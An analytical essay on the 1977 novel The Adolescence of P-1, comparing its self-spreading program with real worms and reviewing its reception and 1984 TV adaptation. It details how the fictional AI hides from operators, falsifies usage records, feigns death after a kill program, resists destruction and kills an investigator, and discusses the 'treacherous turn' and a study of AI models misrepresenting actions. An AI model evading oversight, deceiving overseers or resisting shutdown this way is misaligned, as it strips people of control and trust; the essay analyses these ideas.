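This program did not need supervisor privileges, because users ran it themselves and were already allowed to send mail. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003) called it a worm disguised as a holiday greeting. Spafford regarded later programs that depended on someone running them as closer to Trojan horses.

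Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the last of these programs on November 2, 1988. His worm broke into computers without anyone's help. It used flaws in two network services, guessed passwords, and took advantage of lists that let users on one machine run programs on another without a password. It found new targets by reading files on each captured computer that listed other computers. It first sent a 99-line program to the new machine, which then fetched the rest of the worm from the machine that had sent it.

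The Morris worm spread very quickly. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) describes a machine at the University of Utah that was infected at 8:49 in the evening and was unusable at 10:06 under the load of extra copies. An administrator killed them all at 10:20, but the machine was overloaded again within about twenty minutes. Morris told the jury that he had meant to put one copy on each computer and that a programming error had let the worm run out of control.

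Spafford estimated that the Morris worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines on the Internet. Even if it took a full day to reach that many, the number of infected machines doubled about every two hours on average. P-1's spread to 114 computers on the first day is therefore plausible for a program with a working attack and a network to spread through, although the Morris worm had much faster lines.

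The worm then stopped at 5 to 10% of the network. It ran only on Sun-3s and DEC VAXes that used Berkeley's version of Unix or a close relative. It also needed the Internet's own protocols, so it couldn't cross to BITNET, which had carried the Christmas Tree program the year before. Within 12 hours, programmers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it, and by the next evening they had repairs for all the flaws it used. Morris's worm had no equivalent of P-1's second phase, the three years of slow growth into unfamiliar systems, because it couldn't find new attacks when the old ones stopped working.

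| | Creeper | PARC worms | Christmas Tree | Morris worm | P-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1971 | late 1970s | 1987 | 1988 | 1974 (in the novel) |
| Owners' permission | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Could spread without a user's help | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Needed supervisor privileges | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Most machines at once | 28 or fewer | about 120 | no reliable count | 3,000–6,000 | 20,000 or more |
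| Learned new attacks | no | no | no | no | yes |

The Morris worm came closest to learning, since it collected the names of other computers and cracked passwords as it spread. But Seeley found that it didn't pass the cracked passwords on, so each new copy started with the same built-in password list. It also didn't try to gain the highest privileges on a machine, and made no special use of them if it got them. P-1's method starts with taking over the supervisor, but a worm can spread without doing that. P-1 needs the supervisor mainly to keep other people's computer memory and hide that it has done so.

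### Evidence of influence

Bob Williamson, reviewing the novel for Palo Alto Networks, says that Ryan turned the true story of Creeper into fiction and that the Morris worm later used methods Ryan had predicted.

He gives no evidence for the first claim, and it is probably wrong. He describes Creeper as spreading across the ARPANET "like wildfire", but the original didn't copy itself. Ryan would also have had some trouble hearing about Creeper. As late as 1982, Shoch and Hupp needed help from friends in the ARPANET community to piece together a short history of such programs, and they warned that it might be inaccurate. Ryan, as far as anyone knows, worked with commercial computers. The novel itself points to a different source, Gardner's article on matchboxes.

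If the novel influenced any real program, the PARC worms are the best candidate, because Shoch and Hupp certainly knew it. They first reported on the work in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* in May 1980, after the novel was published. But their 1982 paper mentions Ryan only in the acknowledgements, where they recommend his novel and Ethan Shedley's *The Medusa Conspiracy* to readers who like both science fiction and programs that run on many machines. They quote John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* at length and took the word "worm" from it. Even Brunner's novel may have given them little more than the name, because they were already experimenting when a colleague pointed out its relevance.

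A few days after the worm struck, Morris's mother told reporters that Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* had been her son's primer on computer viruses when he was a teenager, and was one of the most tattered books in his room. The Los Angeles Times article that reported this, *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, doesn't mention Ryan.

Morris had also heard about a real worm, according to Winalski, who wrote that in 1980 he accidentally brought down DEC's internal engineering network of about 100 machines with a worm of his own. Winalski said a project leader at DEC told Morris about it when Morris was a summer intern there. In the same exchange, which Cross quoted, other people suggested Brunner's novel and the PARC papers as possible inspirations, but nobody suggested *The Adolescence of P-1*.

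Rob Rosenberger, a consultant who ran a website on computer virus myths, makes the strongest claim for Ryan's influence. In 1997, he wrote in Scientific American's *When did the term 'computer virus' arise?* that Brunner's and Ryan's novels "helped to promote the concept of a replicating program". That may well be true of the programmers who read them, but he doesn't name anyone who wrote such a program because of either book.

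So there is no evidence that the novel inspired any of these four programs, and it can't have inspired Creeper, which is older. Resemblance alone doesn't show influence. The 1983 film *WarGames*, for example, ends with a military computer learning from games of noughts and crosses that it can't win a nuclear war. This sounds a good deal like Ryan's novel, but the screenwriters may not have read it.

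Williamson's second claim is partly right. Ryan described a program that breaks into other people's computers through software flaws, spreads without help and hides itself. No real program is known to have done all of this across a network until Morris's did, eleven years later. But Ryan wasn't the first to imagine a program that spreads by itself. David Gerrold had put one in *When HARLIE Was One* in 1972, and Brunner had put another in his novel. When a Los Angeles Times reporter called him about Morris, Brunner recalled being asked whether an earlier book of his had inspired a real kidnapping. He had answered that it was "steam engine time", meaning that once conditions are right for an invention, somebody is bound to come up with it. By the mid-1970s many computers were exchanging data over telephone lines, and anyone who had watched a program run out of control on one machine could imagine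 it happening on several.

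## How the program hides and how it uses people

P-1 stays hidden on other people's computers for years through a mixture of concealment and deception, which most summaries treat as a single talent. Gregory wrote some of the concealment into the program before he released it, and P-1 later improved on his work. In a few episodes, P-1 also deceives a particular person by making them believe something false. Unlike concealment, which even a stick insect is capable of, deception requires some idea of what the other person believes.

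### Concealment that Gregory wrote

Gregory gave the program its hidden memory area, its order to avoid detection and its rule about self-deletion. He added more after the University of Waterloo caught him.

A program with the supervisor's privileges could have hidden memory from the staff of a System/360 without much difficulty. The supervisor kept a list of free memory and gave each job a piece of it. If an intruder took a block off the list without recording it against any job, the supervisor would never give that block to anyone else. The staff would notice the missing block only if they added up the figures. On a machine with 512K, for example, the supervisor might take 100K and the jobs 300K, with 62K listed as free, which leaves 50K unaccounted for.

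The false usage reports are probably Gregory's work as well. Palo Alto Networks' review lists them among the powers P-1 got by running as the supervisor, along with rewriting the operating system and disabling the computer's "blinking lights". They appear in the review's account while Gregory is still checking on the program's progress. A short routine that changed the supervisor's records before they reached the disk would have been enough. But according to the same review, P-1 was good at changing its own routines to avoid being stopped, so it's hard to know where Gregory's work ended.

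### What the operators could have noticed

An IBM manual of the period, *System Management Facilities*, describes an accounting option for OS/360 that recorded the processor time and memory each job used, and how long the processor was idle. Suppose that in one hour the jobs use 35 minutes of processor time, the processor is idle for 15, and the supervisor uses the remaining 10. If P-1 runs for five of the idle minutes, the recorded idle time drops to 10 minutes and the time not recorded as either job time or idle time rises to 15. P-1 could hide this by adding five minutes to the recorded idle time.

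P-1 could not have altered every record. Many customers rented their System/360s for a basic monthly charge that covered a fixed number of hours, and no program could turn back the meter that counted them. IBM's *System/360 Principles of Operation* describes a "wait" light on the control panel that came on whenever the processor was idle. The light followed the processor's state, so P-1 could not have kept it on while working either. But the processor switched so quickly between working and waiting that an operator would have seen only a slightly dimmer light.

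Slow response would have been a more obvious sign of P-1, at least to people at terminals. P-1 could mostly avoid slowing the system by running only when no one else needed the processor and giving memory back when another job needed it.

The printed memory dump was a greater danger to P-1. After a serious failure, operators could load a small separate program that printed all of core memory for a programmer to study. It ran without the supervisor, so a doctored supervisor couldn't make it skip anything. P-1 would have been protected by the length of the printout. At 32 bytes to a line and 60 lines to a page, a dump of 512K ran to about 270 pages of numbers, and the programmer was usually looking for something else.

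Small discrepancies sometimes expose an intruder. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer looking after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, tried to explain a 75-cent difference between two sets of accounts. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), he describes how the discrepancy led him to a man in West Germany who was using the laboratory's machines to search for military secrets.

P-1 would have to escape that kind of curiosity at 20,000 sites. If each site had a one in a thousand chance of finding it in a given year, about 20 sites would find it each year, and the probability that none would is roughly one in 500 million (0.999^20,000). For P-1 to have an even chance of going undetected for a year, the risk at each site would have to be below about one in 29,000. These figures assume that the sites are independent and that whoever finds the program recognises it. Many programmers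 would have mistaken a strange block of code for a fault in their own system. But customers sent IBM reports of faults they couldn't fix, and someone there would eventually have compared two of them.

### Concealment that P-1 improved

Hiding its telephone bills would take cunning that Gregory probably didn't program into P-1. An ordinary dial-up modem carried about 1,200 bits a second, so sending P-1's 115-megabyte history file once would have taken nearly nine days. If long-distance calls cost 25 cents a minute, that would have cost about $3,200. Palo Alto Networks' review says P-1 hides its communication costs through the banks' computers, but doesn't explain how. It might pay the bills from other people's accounts, or change the ledgers of the companies whose lines it uses. Either way, the telephone company would still send an itemised bill, and a clerk could question a week of calls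 to Chicago.

The telephone company would have been a better place to hide the calls. Its exchanges recorded long-distance calls on tape, and its accounting computers turned the tapes into bills. Once P-1 was in those computers, it could have removed a call before anyone printed it. But P-1 could hardly have learned by trial and error that someone might question a call a month later, so this episode makes most sense after P-1 has begun to read.

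According to the same review, P-1 also leaves a machine if it thinks anyone there might suspect it. This builds on Gregory's rule about deletion, which concerned the needs of the host computer, but suspicion is harder to judge than those needs. P-1 might watch for an unexpected memory dump or read a memo, typed on a computer, about accounts that don't balance.

Leaving a computer would not remove all the evidence of P-1. Computer centres regularly copied their disks to tape and put the tapes on a shelf, where P-1 couldn't reach them. A tape made while P-1 was there might contain its changes to the supervisor. If the staff later restored the disk from that tape, they could also bring back an old copy of P-1, which would have no record of why the newer one had left.

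### The program that was meant to kill it

When Gregory sends his killer program, the System stops answering, and he believes that the experiment is over. P-1 probably isn't deceiving him on purpose yet, though its silence looks like the novel's first deliberate lie. In Palo Alto Networks' account, P-1 only later comes across the name Gregory Burgess in its own code and begins to wonder who he is, so at this point it can't be trying to mislead him.

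The System's orders to avoid notice are enough to explain its silence, since somebody might notice any reply to a status command. It may also have been unable to reply. If some copies had changed, by chance or through learning, so that they no longer accepted outside commands, the killer program would have removed the copies that still did and left the others to spread. This second explanation can't be the whole story, because P-1 answers the same status command years later, so it must have kept the routine or rebuilt it.

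Gregory's mistake was to rely on a test that would give the same result whether the program was dead or keeping quiet. Suppose he had thought it 60% likely that the killer had worked, 30% likely that the System was alive and would answer, and 10% likely that it was alive and would keep quiet. Silence rules out only the possibility that it was alive and would answer. The chance that the System is dead rises to 86%, but it is still six times as likely to be dead as to be hiding, the same as before. To learn more, he would have had to examine one of the 114 computers.

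### How Burke identifies a program

John Burke, the Navy investigator, doesn't see through P-1 at first. In a blog post also titled *The Adolescence of P-1*, the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer (2009) quotes the novel's narrator as saying that the program had "snookered John Burke" and the whole security arrangement around Pi-Delta and the Pentagon. That may mean only that P-1 got past his defences. Unless it also fed Burke false information, it was hiding from an organisation, and he happened to be the man in charge.

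Burke later works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Gregory. The published summaries don't give his reasoning, so the evidence suggested here is a guess. A person at a terminal types a few characters a second, stops to think, and eventually sleeps. P-1 would do none of these things, and it could try to enter through several lines at once. If Burke followed the lines back, he would find unattended computers at the other end. A memory dump from one of those computers might then show him the program's code.

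Burke would need another step to get from the code to Gregory, since the comments that gave P-1 his name would not appear in a dump. He might have found a copy of the source, or used Waterloo's records to find out which students had lost their computer accounts for this sort of thing. He might also have followed the money to Gregory's company. D J Rout, a reader on Goodreads, calls Burke a forerunner of the fiercely intelligent spies of later cyberpunk fiction, and any of these routes would fit that description.

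### Why P-1 goes to Gregory

By the time P-1 gets in touch, it can move money and read files, but it needs a person to build the Crysto memory it wants to live in. Palo Alto Networks' reviewer adds that P-1 was tired of lurking, because it had to keep up the daily work of all its host computers while it tried to learn.

Gregory is a sensible choice for P-1 because he understands the program and, having written it, has his own reasons for not calling the police. Kirkus Reviews says P-1 locates him "coolly" and puts him to work recruiting the one scientist it needs. These points support the view that P-1 chose him out of calculation, and that motive explains the job well.

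After hiding for years, P-1 contacts Gregory by stopping a company's mainframe in the middle of the working day and printing his name in front of his boss. It could have waited until he was alone at a terminal, or offered a stranger a job by letter without ever mentioning that it was a computer. Curiosity about the person named in its code, or some attachment to him, fits this behaviour better than caution does, though Ryan may have chosen the scene for dramatic effect.

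The payments are consistent with calculation. P-1 controls bank computers, so it can transfer money, and Palo Alto Networks' reviewer says it could even manufacture it. P-1 presents its support for the Crysto work as a grant. This looks like deception, at least of the banks and anyone who checked the company's books, but the summaries don't make clear what Dr. Hundley knew when he joined. He must have learned the truth before he and Gregory went to Pi-Delta, since they went there to negotiate with P-1. Gregory knows whom he works for, and *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* says he helps willingly at first.

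### The profiles and Burke's death

P-1 compiles detailed personality profiles of everyone it deals with, drawing on government files and flight bookings. The profiles are plainly a tool for prediction, although loneliness might also give P-1 an interest in people. P-1 concludes from Burke's profile that he is dangerous. It then alters a flight controller's display, so the controller gives the wrong instructions and Burke's plane crashes.

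This is the clearest deception in the novel, because P-1 has to know what the controller will believe when he sees the false display and what he will then tell the pilot. P-1's access is also plausible. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration's regional control centres used the IBM 9020, which IBM had built from System/360 processors, so P-1 would already have known its instruction set.

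Killing a particular man this way would be less certain than the plot makes it seem. The pilot had an altimeter and, in good weather, could see the ground. In cloud he would have depended much more on the controller. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misread their approach clearance as permission to descend at once. A false altitude on a controller's screen might well have caused the same kind of crash.

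P-1 probably killed Burke out of calculation rather than attachment to Gregory, although Burke had threatened Gregory with prison and P-1 may have had that in mind. The calculation was bad because Burke's death left the institution he worked for in place, and the military soon decided that P-1 was unstable. Even an accurate profile of Burke would not have let P-1 predict how his colleagues would react to his death.

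Burke may not be the only victim. The Palo Alto Networks reviewer attributes more than one death to P-1's control of hospital and transport computers, but names no one. *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* describes P-1 as going from wanting safety to wanting murder.

### Pi-Delta, the assault and the explosion

Self-interest is enough to explain why P-1 agreed to guard Pi-Delta. The arrangement gives P-1 the secure home it had failed to take over on its own, and also helps it by making it responsible for watching the staff. P-1 may also have been glad to help Gregory, but it gave up nothing to do so.

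The ending is harder to interpret. P-1 fights the soldiers with explosives, then is persuaded to stop in order to save lives. That looks like concern for people, perhaps above all for Gregory, who is in the building. SF Encyclopedia reads it in moral terms, describing a program that "must decide the proper thing to do" and, fortunately for the humans, moves towards adulthood.

The epilogue allows a colder interpretation of P-1's surrender. Something answers Linda at Waterloo some months later, so at least part of P-1 was not in the building, or got out before the soldiers destroyed the antennas. If P-1 knew that, it had much less to lose by surrendering than it seemed to. The military would believe it was dead, as Gregory had after the silence years before, but this time P-1 would know whom it was fooling. Jay, another reader on Goodreads, thought that P-1's decision in the last couple of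 pages contradicted the purpose it had stated a page or two earlier, until the epilogue made sense of it.

But the explosion after Gregory's death counts against a planned escape. If P-1 had wanted to fake its own death, it could have let the soldiers finish laying their charges. Instead, it kills the people it has just agreed to spare, and only after they have killed Gregory. Grief or anger, not calculation, explains the timing. The publisher's blurb on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, quotes a New York Times review that called P-1 "little more than a baby emotionally". That description seems to fit this scene better than SF Encyclopedia's account of a program growing up.

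The source of P-1's attachment to Gregory is less clear. Jay traces its haughty, aggressive and paranoid character to the two aims Gregory gave it, gathering resources and staying hidden. Affection for him doesn't follow from either. P-1 could have learned about love and loyalty from Dickens, one of the novelists it reads, but a description of affection would be just as useful to a program that only imitated it. When P-1 tells Gregory "I don't want to die", the words would affect him whether or not P-1 felt anything. In another entry, on stories about conscious machines, SF Encyclopedia lists the novel among those that "inevitably tend to the anthropocentric", and here Ryan does seem to have given his program a human reaction without showing how it developed.

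### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for when a system behaves well while it is weak and acts otherwise once it is strong. He was worried about safety tests in which developers confine an AI system and plan to release it once it has cooperated for long enough. A system with harmful aims will cooperate just as a harmless one would, if it is clever enough to see that this is how to get out. It will stop cooperating once it is so strong that nobody can prevent it from doing what it wants. Developers therefore can't tell from good behaviour in the test which kind of system they have, much as Gregory couldn't tell from silence whether his program was dead.

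P-1 follows some of this pattern at Pi-Delta. It cooperates with Gregory while it needs new memory, and accepts work from the military when that gets it into the building. Once it is the guard, it kills the man who investigated it. *Book Review* says Gregory and the Pentagon's experts realise too late that P-1's ambitions go far beyond serving its creator.

The earlier part of the story doesn't fit the pattern of a program that behaves well under observation while it is weak. When P-1 is weakest, it disobeys its only user and hides from everyone else, so nobody sees good behaviour that could mislead them. P-1 is also fairly open with Gregory later, when it tells him that it wants more memory and a safe place to keep it.

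Bostrom allowed that a system might turn without any earlier pretence if it kept the same aim but discovered a new way of achieving it. This describes Burke's death better than deliberate pretence does. P-1 wanted safety all along, and killing became another way to get it once P-1 had a profile that marked Burke as a threat and a screen it could alter. Deliberate pretence also occurs outside fiction. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that AI models from several companies sometimes hid or misrepresented what they were doing in controlled tests.

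P-1 also gets the timing wrong. Bostrom's system waits until resistance is hopeless and then strikes without warning. P-1 is hardest to destroy while it is spread over 20,000 computers whose owners don't know it is there, but it turns violent after it has moved its main operations into one building, at an address the army knows.

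## Reviews, programmers' opinions and the 1984 television film

The first reviewers enjoyed P-1 as a character and cared little about how it worked. Kirkus Reviews found the technical parts "at times almost impossible to follow, but who cares?" It called P-1 "outrageously fetching" and Ryan a born storyteller. Its main complaint was that Ryan liked arch effects, such as having beads of perspiration "make their appearance" on people's foreheads rather than appear.

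The New York Times liked the idea of the computer as a child, took it to be the reason for the title, and thought Ryan had done "a bang-up job". The review is known today mainly from a publisher's blurb, which PaperBackSwap reproduces without the reviewer's name or the date. The blurb doesn't show where the publisher's copy ends and the newspaper's words begin. The publisher probably wrote the opening, which calls P-1 the most charming and frightening literary child since Mycroft Holmes, the talking computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). The quotation seems to start with the next remark, that the book is part science fiction and part crime novel.

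Open Library's copy of the blurb has "[The author]" in one sentence where PaperBackSwap's has Ryan's name. Publishers use square brackets to mark changes to a quotation, so that sentence at least looks like a real one. The mention of crime suggests that the review may have appeared in the paper's crime fiction column, which its music critic Harold Schonberg wrote in those years as Newgate Callendar. The blurb also has four cuts, which could have removed any objections the reviewer had. Other press reviews from the 1970s are hard to find.

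Two bloggers who reviewed the novel more than thirty years later both gave it four stars out of five. *Book Review* called it "old school proto-cyberpunk" and compared it with Daniel Suarez's *Daemon*, in which a dead game designer's program runs loose on the Internet. The other blogger, in *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014*, listed seven other novels from his collection whose authors had apparently written only one, and thought Ryan's was better than any he had read. He skimmed the densest jargon and found the story "somewhat plausible", which suggests that Ryan writes convincingly, but he had never programmed anything beyond typing web pages by hand and could not check the details.

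He was less charmed by Gregory, whom Kirkus had called "likably amoral". He describes Gregory as exploitative, and quotes the narrator on the character's plan to bring "sexual enlightenment to every coed on campus". He says the same of P-1, which treats other people's computers much as Gregory treats women. He did enjoy the novel's dry humour, including its two jokes about sphincters.

### Programmers' recollections

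John Shoch and Jon Hupp are the earliest programmers known to have recommended the book. They recommended it as entertainment and did not claim it was accurate.

Larry Sheldon's 2015 message to a mailing list on Internet history is more useful, because he was working with mainframes when the novel came out and his objections are specific. He knew Univac's operating system and so doubted the program, but he found the people even harder to believe. The plot depended on many administrators who never cross-checked anything, approved bills without thinking and left doors unlocked. He had been sure that no computer centre was so lax.

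Ryan may have known better than Sheldon, who was judging mainly from the computer centres he knew. A troubleshooter sees many centres, usually when something has gone wrong. In April 1976 the US General Accounting Office reported that federal computers were initiating more than 1.7 billion payments and other actions a year without anyone checking whether they were correct. An organisation that worked like this could easily have paid a telephone bill that P-1 had run up.

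The networking, however, had seemed reasonable to Sheldon in 1977. In 2015 it struck him as crude, and he realised that he had once used the same methods himself and believed they were as good as they would ever get. This is good evidence that Ryan described the communications of his time accurately, although Sheldon misremembered the speed of dial-up connections as 1.3 megabits a second, about a thousand times faster than the ordinary modems of the period.

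More recent mentions come from programmers who liked the book but don't explain why. In December 2025 someone on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked for fiction that programmers would enjoy. A user called code_Whisperer listed seven titles, including *Daemon* and Ryan's novel, which the user labelled "vintage". Ten other people replied in the thread, *Ask HN*, and none mentioned Ryan. One of them recommended several older novels about thinking computers, including *When HARLIE Was One* and *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

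Viktor Toth's web page *Genesis Node* is weaker evidence of programmers' opinions of Ryan's novel than it looks. In the early 1980s Toth wrote a simulator for an imaginary computer made of a great many very simple processors. About 43 years later he showed it to ChatGPT, and the conversation turned to the novel. Toth said he could almost imagine a story in which P-1 ran on his design. ChatGPT offered to write one, and Toth thought that story was "quite brilliant".

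In the story, a programmer called Viktor runs his old simulator again, and it starts printing messages that aren't in the code. It calls itself P-1 and thanks him for building its bones. One line calls *The Adolescence of P-1* one of Viktor's favourite novels, but ChatGPT wrote that line, and Toth doesn't say so in his own introduction, which shows only that he knew the book well enough to connect it with a machine built from many small parts.

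### The Cybersecurity Canon nomination

Bob Williamson's 2018 review made much larger claims for the novel. He wrote the review for the Cybersecurity Canon, which Palo Alto Networks modelled on the baseball and rock-and-roll halls of fame. The company listed more than 25 candidates and invited readers to nominate others. The review is therefore one reader's argument for including the novel, and doesn't show that a panel had honoured the book.

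Williamson recommended the book because it was fun and easy to read and because, in his view, Ryan had foreseen techniques that came into use more than 45 years later, although only 41 years separate the novel from the review. He listed ten things that the book "unknowingly predicted". An item should count as a prediction only if P-1 really does it and it wasn't already familiar in 1977.

| Williamson's item | His reason for including it | Does it count? |
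|---|---|---|
| Internet | P-1 lives on connected mainframes | No. Companies already linked their computers, and the ARPANET dated from 1969 |
| Redundancy | P-1 keeps many copies of itself | No. US air-defence centres had run computers in pairs since the 1950s |
| Peer-to-peer | P-1 can lose many machines and carry on | No. This is redundancy again |
| Command and control | It keeps P-1 alive if one machine has trouble | Partly, but for a different reason |
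| Computer worm | P-1 spreads from system to system | Partly. Other novelists had the idea first |
| Bitcoin mining | P-1 manufactures money | No. P-1 commits bank fraud |
| Brute force | P-1 guesses its way into computers | No. Wartime codebreaking machines worked by trying many settings |
| Artificial intelligence | P-1 adjusts itself to new technology | No. Research on learning machines was already well established |
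| Advanced persistent threat | P-1 stays hidden and falsifies records | Yes |
| Computers as a health threat | P-1 causes deaths through hospital and transport computers | Yes, in broad terms |

In a peer-to-peer network, any machine can request services from any other and provide them in return, with no central machine in charge. P-1's ability to survive losses doesn't show that it works this way. SF Encyclopedia describes its copies as subordinate, which suggests that at least some of them follow commands.

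Williamson could have made a better case for command and control. In computer security, this is the channel through which an intruder sends orders to captured machines and receives their reports. Gregory's status command and the reports it produced fit this description. Criminals began running large numbers of hijacked computers this way around 2000.

The comparison with Bitcoin is the weakest on the list. Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that gives a suitable result when put through a fixed formula, and the system awards new coins to the winner. P-1 has no need to compete, because it controls the banks' computers. People were already stealing through bank computers when Ryan was writing. In 1973 New York police discovered that Roswell Steffen, the chief teller at a branch of the Union Dime Savings Bank, had taken about $1.5 million and hidden the theft by entering false information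 into the bank's computer. A closer parallel to P-1 would be the criminals who, by 2018, were secretly installing mining programs on other people's machines. The more careful criminals limited how much computing power their programs used so that owners would not notice their computers slowing down.

The comparison with an advanced persistent threat works much better. Security specialists have used this term since about 2006 for a capable intruder, often working for a government, who stays inside a chosen organisation's network for months or years. P-1 stays for years, changes its hosts' records, and leaves when someone might suspect it. The main difference is that P-1 takes over almost any computer it can reach. Pi-Delta is the only target it picks out and keeps returning to.

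Computers did become dangerous to patients, though the first well-known deaths were accidental. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987, partly because of programming errors, and several of them died. In May 2017, a deliberate attack with the WannaCry worm locked up hospital computers in England and forced the health service to cancel thousands of appointments. WannaCry spread without anyone's help and did harm in hospitals, so it would have illustrated two of Williamson's items, but he doesn't mention it.

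He mentions in his account of the plot that P-1 educates itself from the books on publishers' computers. This is a better example of foresight than most of those on his list, and language models have made it look more farsighted now than it did when he was writing.

Williamson compiled the list by taking security terms from 2018 and looking for something in the book to match each one. A long thriller about breaking into computers is bound to match a few. The programmers' memories are better evidence of what Ryan knew, because he could observe the computer rooms and telephone lines of the 1970s.

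### The CBC film

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) made *Hide and Seek* for its drama series *For the Record*. René Bonnière, a French-born director who had made dozens of films for a company in Ottawa, directed it from a script by Barry Wexler. TView's *Hide and Seek (1984)* credits Alan Burke as producer and lists the running time as 57 minutes, while TMDB's *Hide and Seek (1984)* lists it as 56. Bob Martin played Gregory, and Ingrid Veninger, who later became a film director, played Jessica. Summaries of the novel mention no one called Jessica, so the character may replace Linda.

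The series *For the Record* was an odd place for a story about a runaway program. In a 1985 history of the series in *Cinema Canada*, the screenwriter Gail Henley describes prime-time dramas about unemployment, euthanasia and violence against wives, all based on careful research. According to *Take One*, a Canadian film magazine, the series aimed to reflect reality and still be entertaining, and some episodes imitated the look of news reports and documentaries. Sig Gerber, the executive producer from 1983, told Henley that he wanted issues that seemed fairly small on the surface, not shows with big headlines.

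Teenagers breaking into computers were topical, though. In the summer of 1983 the American press reported widely on the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had used home computers and modems to enter dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. *WarGames*, in which a high-school student reaches a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war, had opened in June.

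B&S About Movies' *Hide and Seek (1984)* has the fullest account of the CBC's version. Gregory is now a Toronto high school pupil whose friends call him "Hacker". He writes P-1, which becomes self-aware and takes over other systems to expand its consciousness. It then enters a nuclear power station's mainframe and plans to use the station as a weapon to subjugate humanity.

Some viewers have called the film a rip-off of *WarGames*. The B&S reviewer thought this unfair, since Ryan's novel appeared in 1977 and the *WarGames* screenwriters didn't start work until 1979, but he accepted that the American film's success had inspired the CBC to make its own. The younger hero and the nuclear danger support that last point, since both changes bring the film closer to *WarGames* than to Ryan's novel. The news about the 414s could explain Gregory's age equally well, but not the power station.

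### What the changes do to P-1

In the novel, P-1 wants Pi-Delta as a safe home with plenty of computing power, and it becomes violent only when it thinks someone is threatening it. A nuclear station would give P-1 far less of what it needs. The Pickering station, just east of Toronto, used IBM 1800 computers to help control its reactors. Each could have at most 128K of core memory, so a program looking for memory would have had little reason to go there.

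The film therefore has to give P-1 another motive, and the two accounts disagree about it. B&S About Movies says that P-1 chooses the station as a weapon, while TMDB says that it connects to the station by accident. P-1 might connect by accident and then see what it could do with a reactor. If so, the story begins with a mistake, as the novel does, but ends with an ordinary plan for conquest. Ryan's P-1 is more interesting because it becomes dangerous without wanting to rule anyone.

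The threat in the film is also bigger and easier to explain. Ryan's P-1 steals computer time that few people miss, and then kills a man by altering a screen. To see why this is alarming, a reader has to understand what the supervisor does. Everyone understands the danger of losing control of a reactor near a city, and viewers in Toronto had a recent reason to think about it, because a pressure tube had burst in one of the Pickering reactors in August 1983. However, taking over the control computers would not have been enough to cause a disaster at Pickering, because the reactors' shutdown systems worked separately from those computers.

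Moving Gregory to a high school also creates a technical problem. B&S About Movies mentions TRS-80s and Commodore 64s, two popular home computers. Neither had a supervisor state for Gregory to capture. He could still attack mainframes by telephone, but slowly. At 300 bits a second, a common speed for home modems, sending the full 64K memory of a Commodore 64 would take more than half an hour.

None of the descriptions of the film mentions the experimental memory, its inventor Dr. Hundley, or the Navy investigator. The novel's three-year gap would also be hard to keep with a hero who is still at school. The film runs under an hour and had to leave out a good deal, but without the gap, P-1 would lose the years in which it develops on its own.

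### When it was broadcast

The CBC first showed *Hide and Seek* on Sunday, March 4, 1984, between two other films in the series. TMDB and TView give the date as July 1, 1984. The March date is much more likely, because Henley describes *For the Record* as running in February and March. July 1 may be the date of a repeat, or a default entered by someone who knew only the year.

The date of the American broadcast is less certain. The back cover of the July 1985 Baen paperback, as transcribed by Author Wars, calls the film a "1984 PBS-TV movie". The reviewer for B&S About Movies remembers first seeing it on PBS, the American public television network, in a family series called *WonderWorks*. ACM SIGGRAPH's *"Wonder Works" by Omnibus Computer Graphics*, a record of the animated opening titles, says the series was to begin in September 1984. If the reviewer and the cover are both right, PBS showed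 the film between September and December of that year. But Baen may have combined the Canadian film's year with the American network's name, in which case the broadcast could have been in 1985.

*WonderWorks* may also explain why B&S About Movies describes *For the Record* as a daytime series for young adults, but Henley, writing while the series was still running, calls it the CBC's flagship for prime-time drama. The B&S About Movies reviewer thought the children's label had put off the American teenagers who would have enjoyed the film most.

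### How people received it

Very little comment from 1984 survives. Henley's article discusses many episodes of *For the Record*, but *Hide and Seek* appears only in the accompanying lists. The list of foreign sales describes the film as the "biggest sale ever" of any one-hour drama, with twelve buyers: the United States, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Brunei, Ireland, Finland, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

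The list probably refers to money, and an American sale could have brought in more than many small ones. It can't refer to the number of countries, because it shows more than twenty territories for *A Far Cry From Home*, the series' 1981 drama about a battered wife. Foreign broadcasters clearly expected an audience for a film about a teenager and his computer, but the figures don't show how many people watched it or what they thought of it.

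The 2021 review at B&S About Movies is the most detailed opinion available. The reviewer found the film dated and low-budget but intelligent and well made. He recommended it to people who remember Tom Baker's *Doctor Who* fondly, which suggests that the special effects are of a similar standard.

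## Hunger and fear compared with instrumental drives

When P-1 first talks with Gregory, it tells him how it came to have a mind. Gregory had written two aims into the program, to look for more memory and to avoid detection, and P-1 says these were close enough to hunger and fear to start a mind. The program became aware of itself once it held enough memory on captured computers.

The physiologist Derek Denton and colleagues gave a similar explanation of consciousness in animals in *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness* (2009), tracing it to what they called primordial emotions, such as thirst, pain and the hunger for air. Each combines a sensation with a compelling intention to act on it. Gregory's program has something like the intention, because it looks for memory as persistently as a thirsty animal looks for water, but nothing in his design would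 supply the sensation. Its drive also differs from hunger, which stops after a meal, because Gregory told the program to take as much memory as it could.

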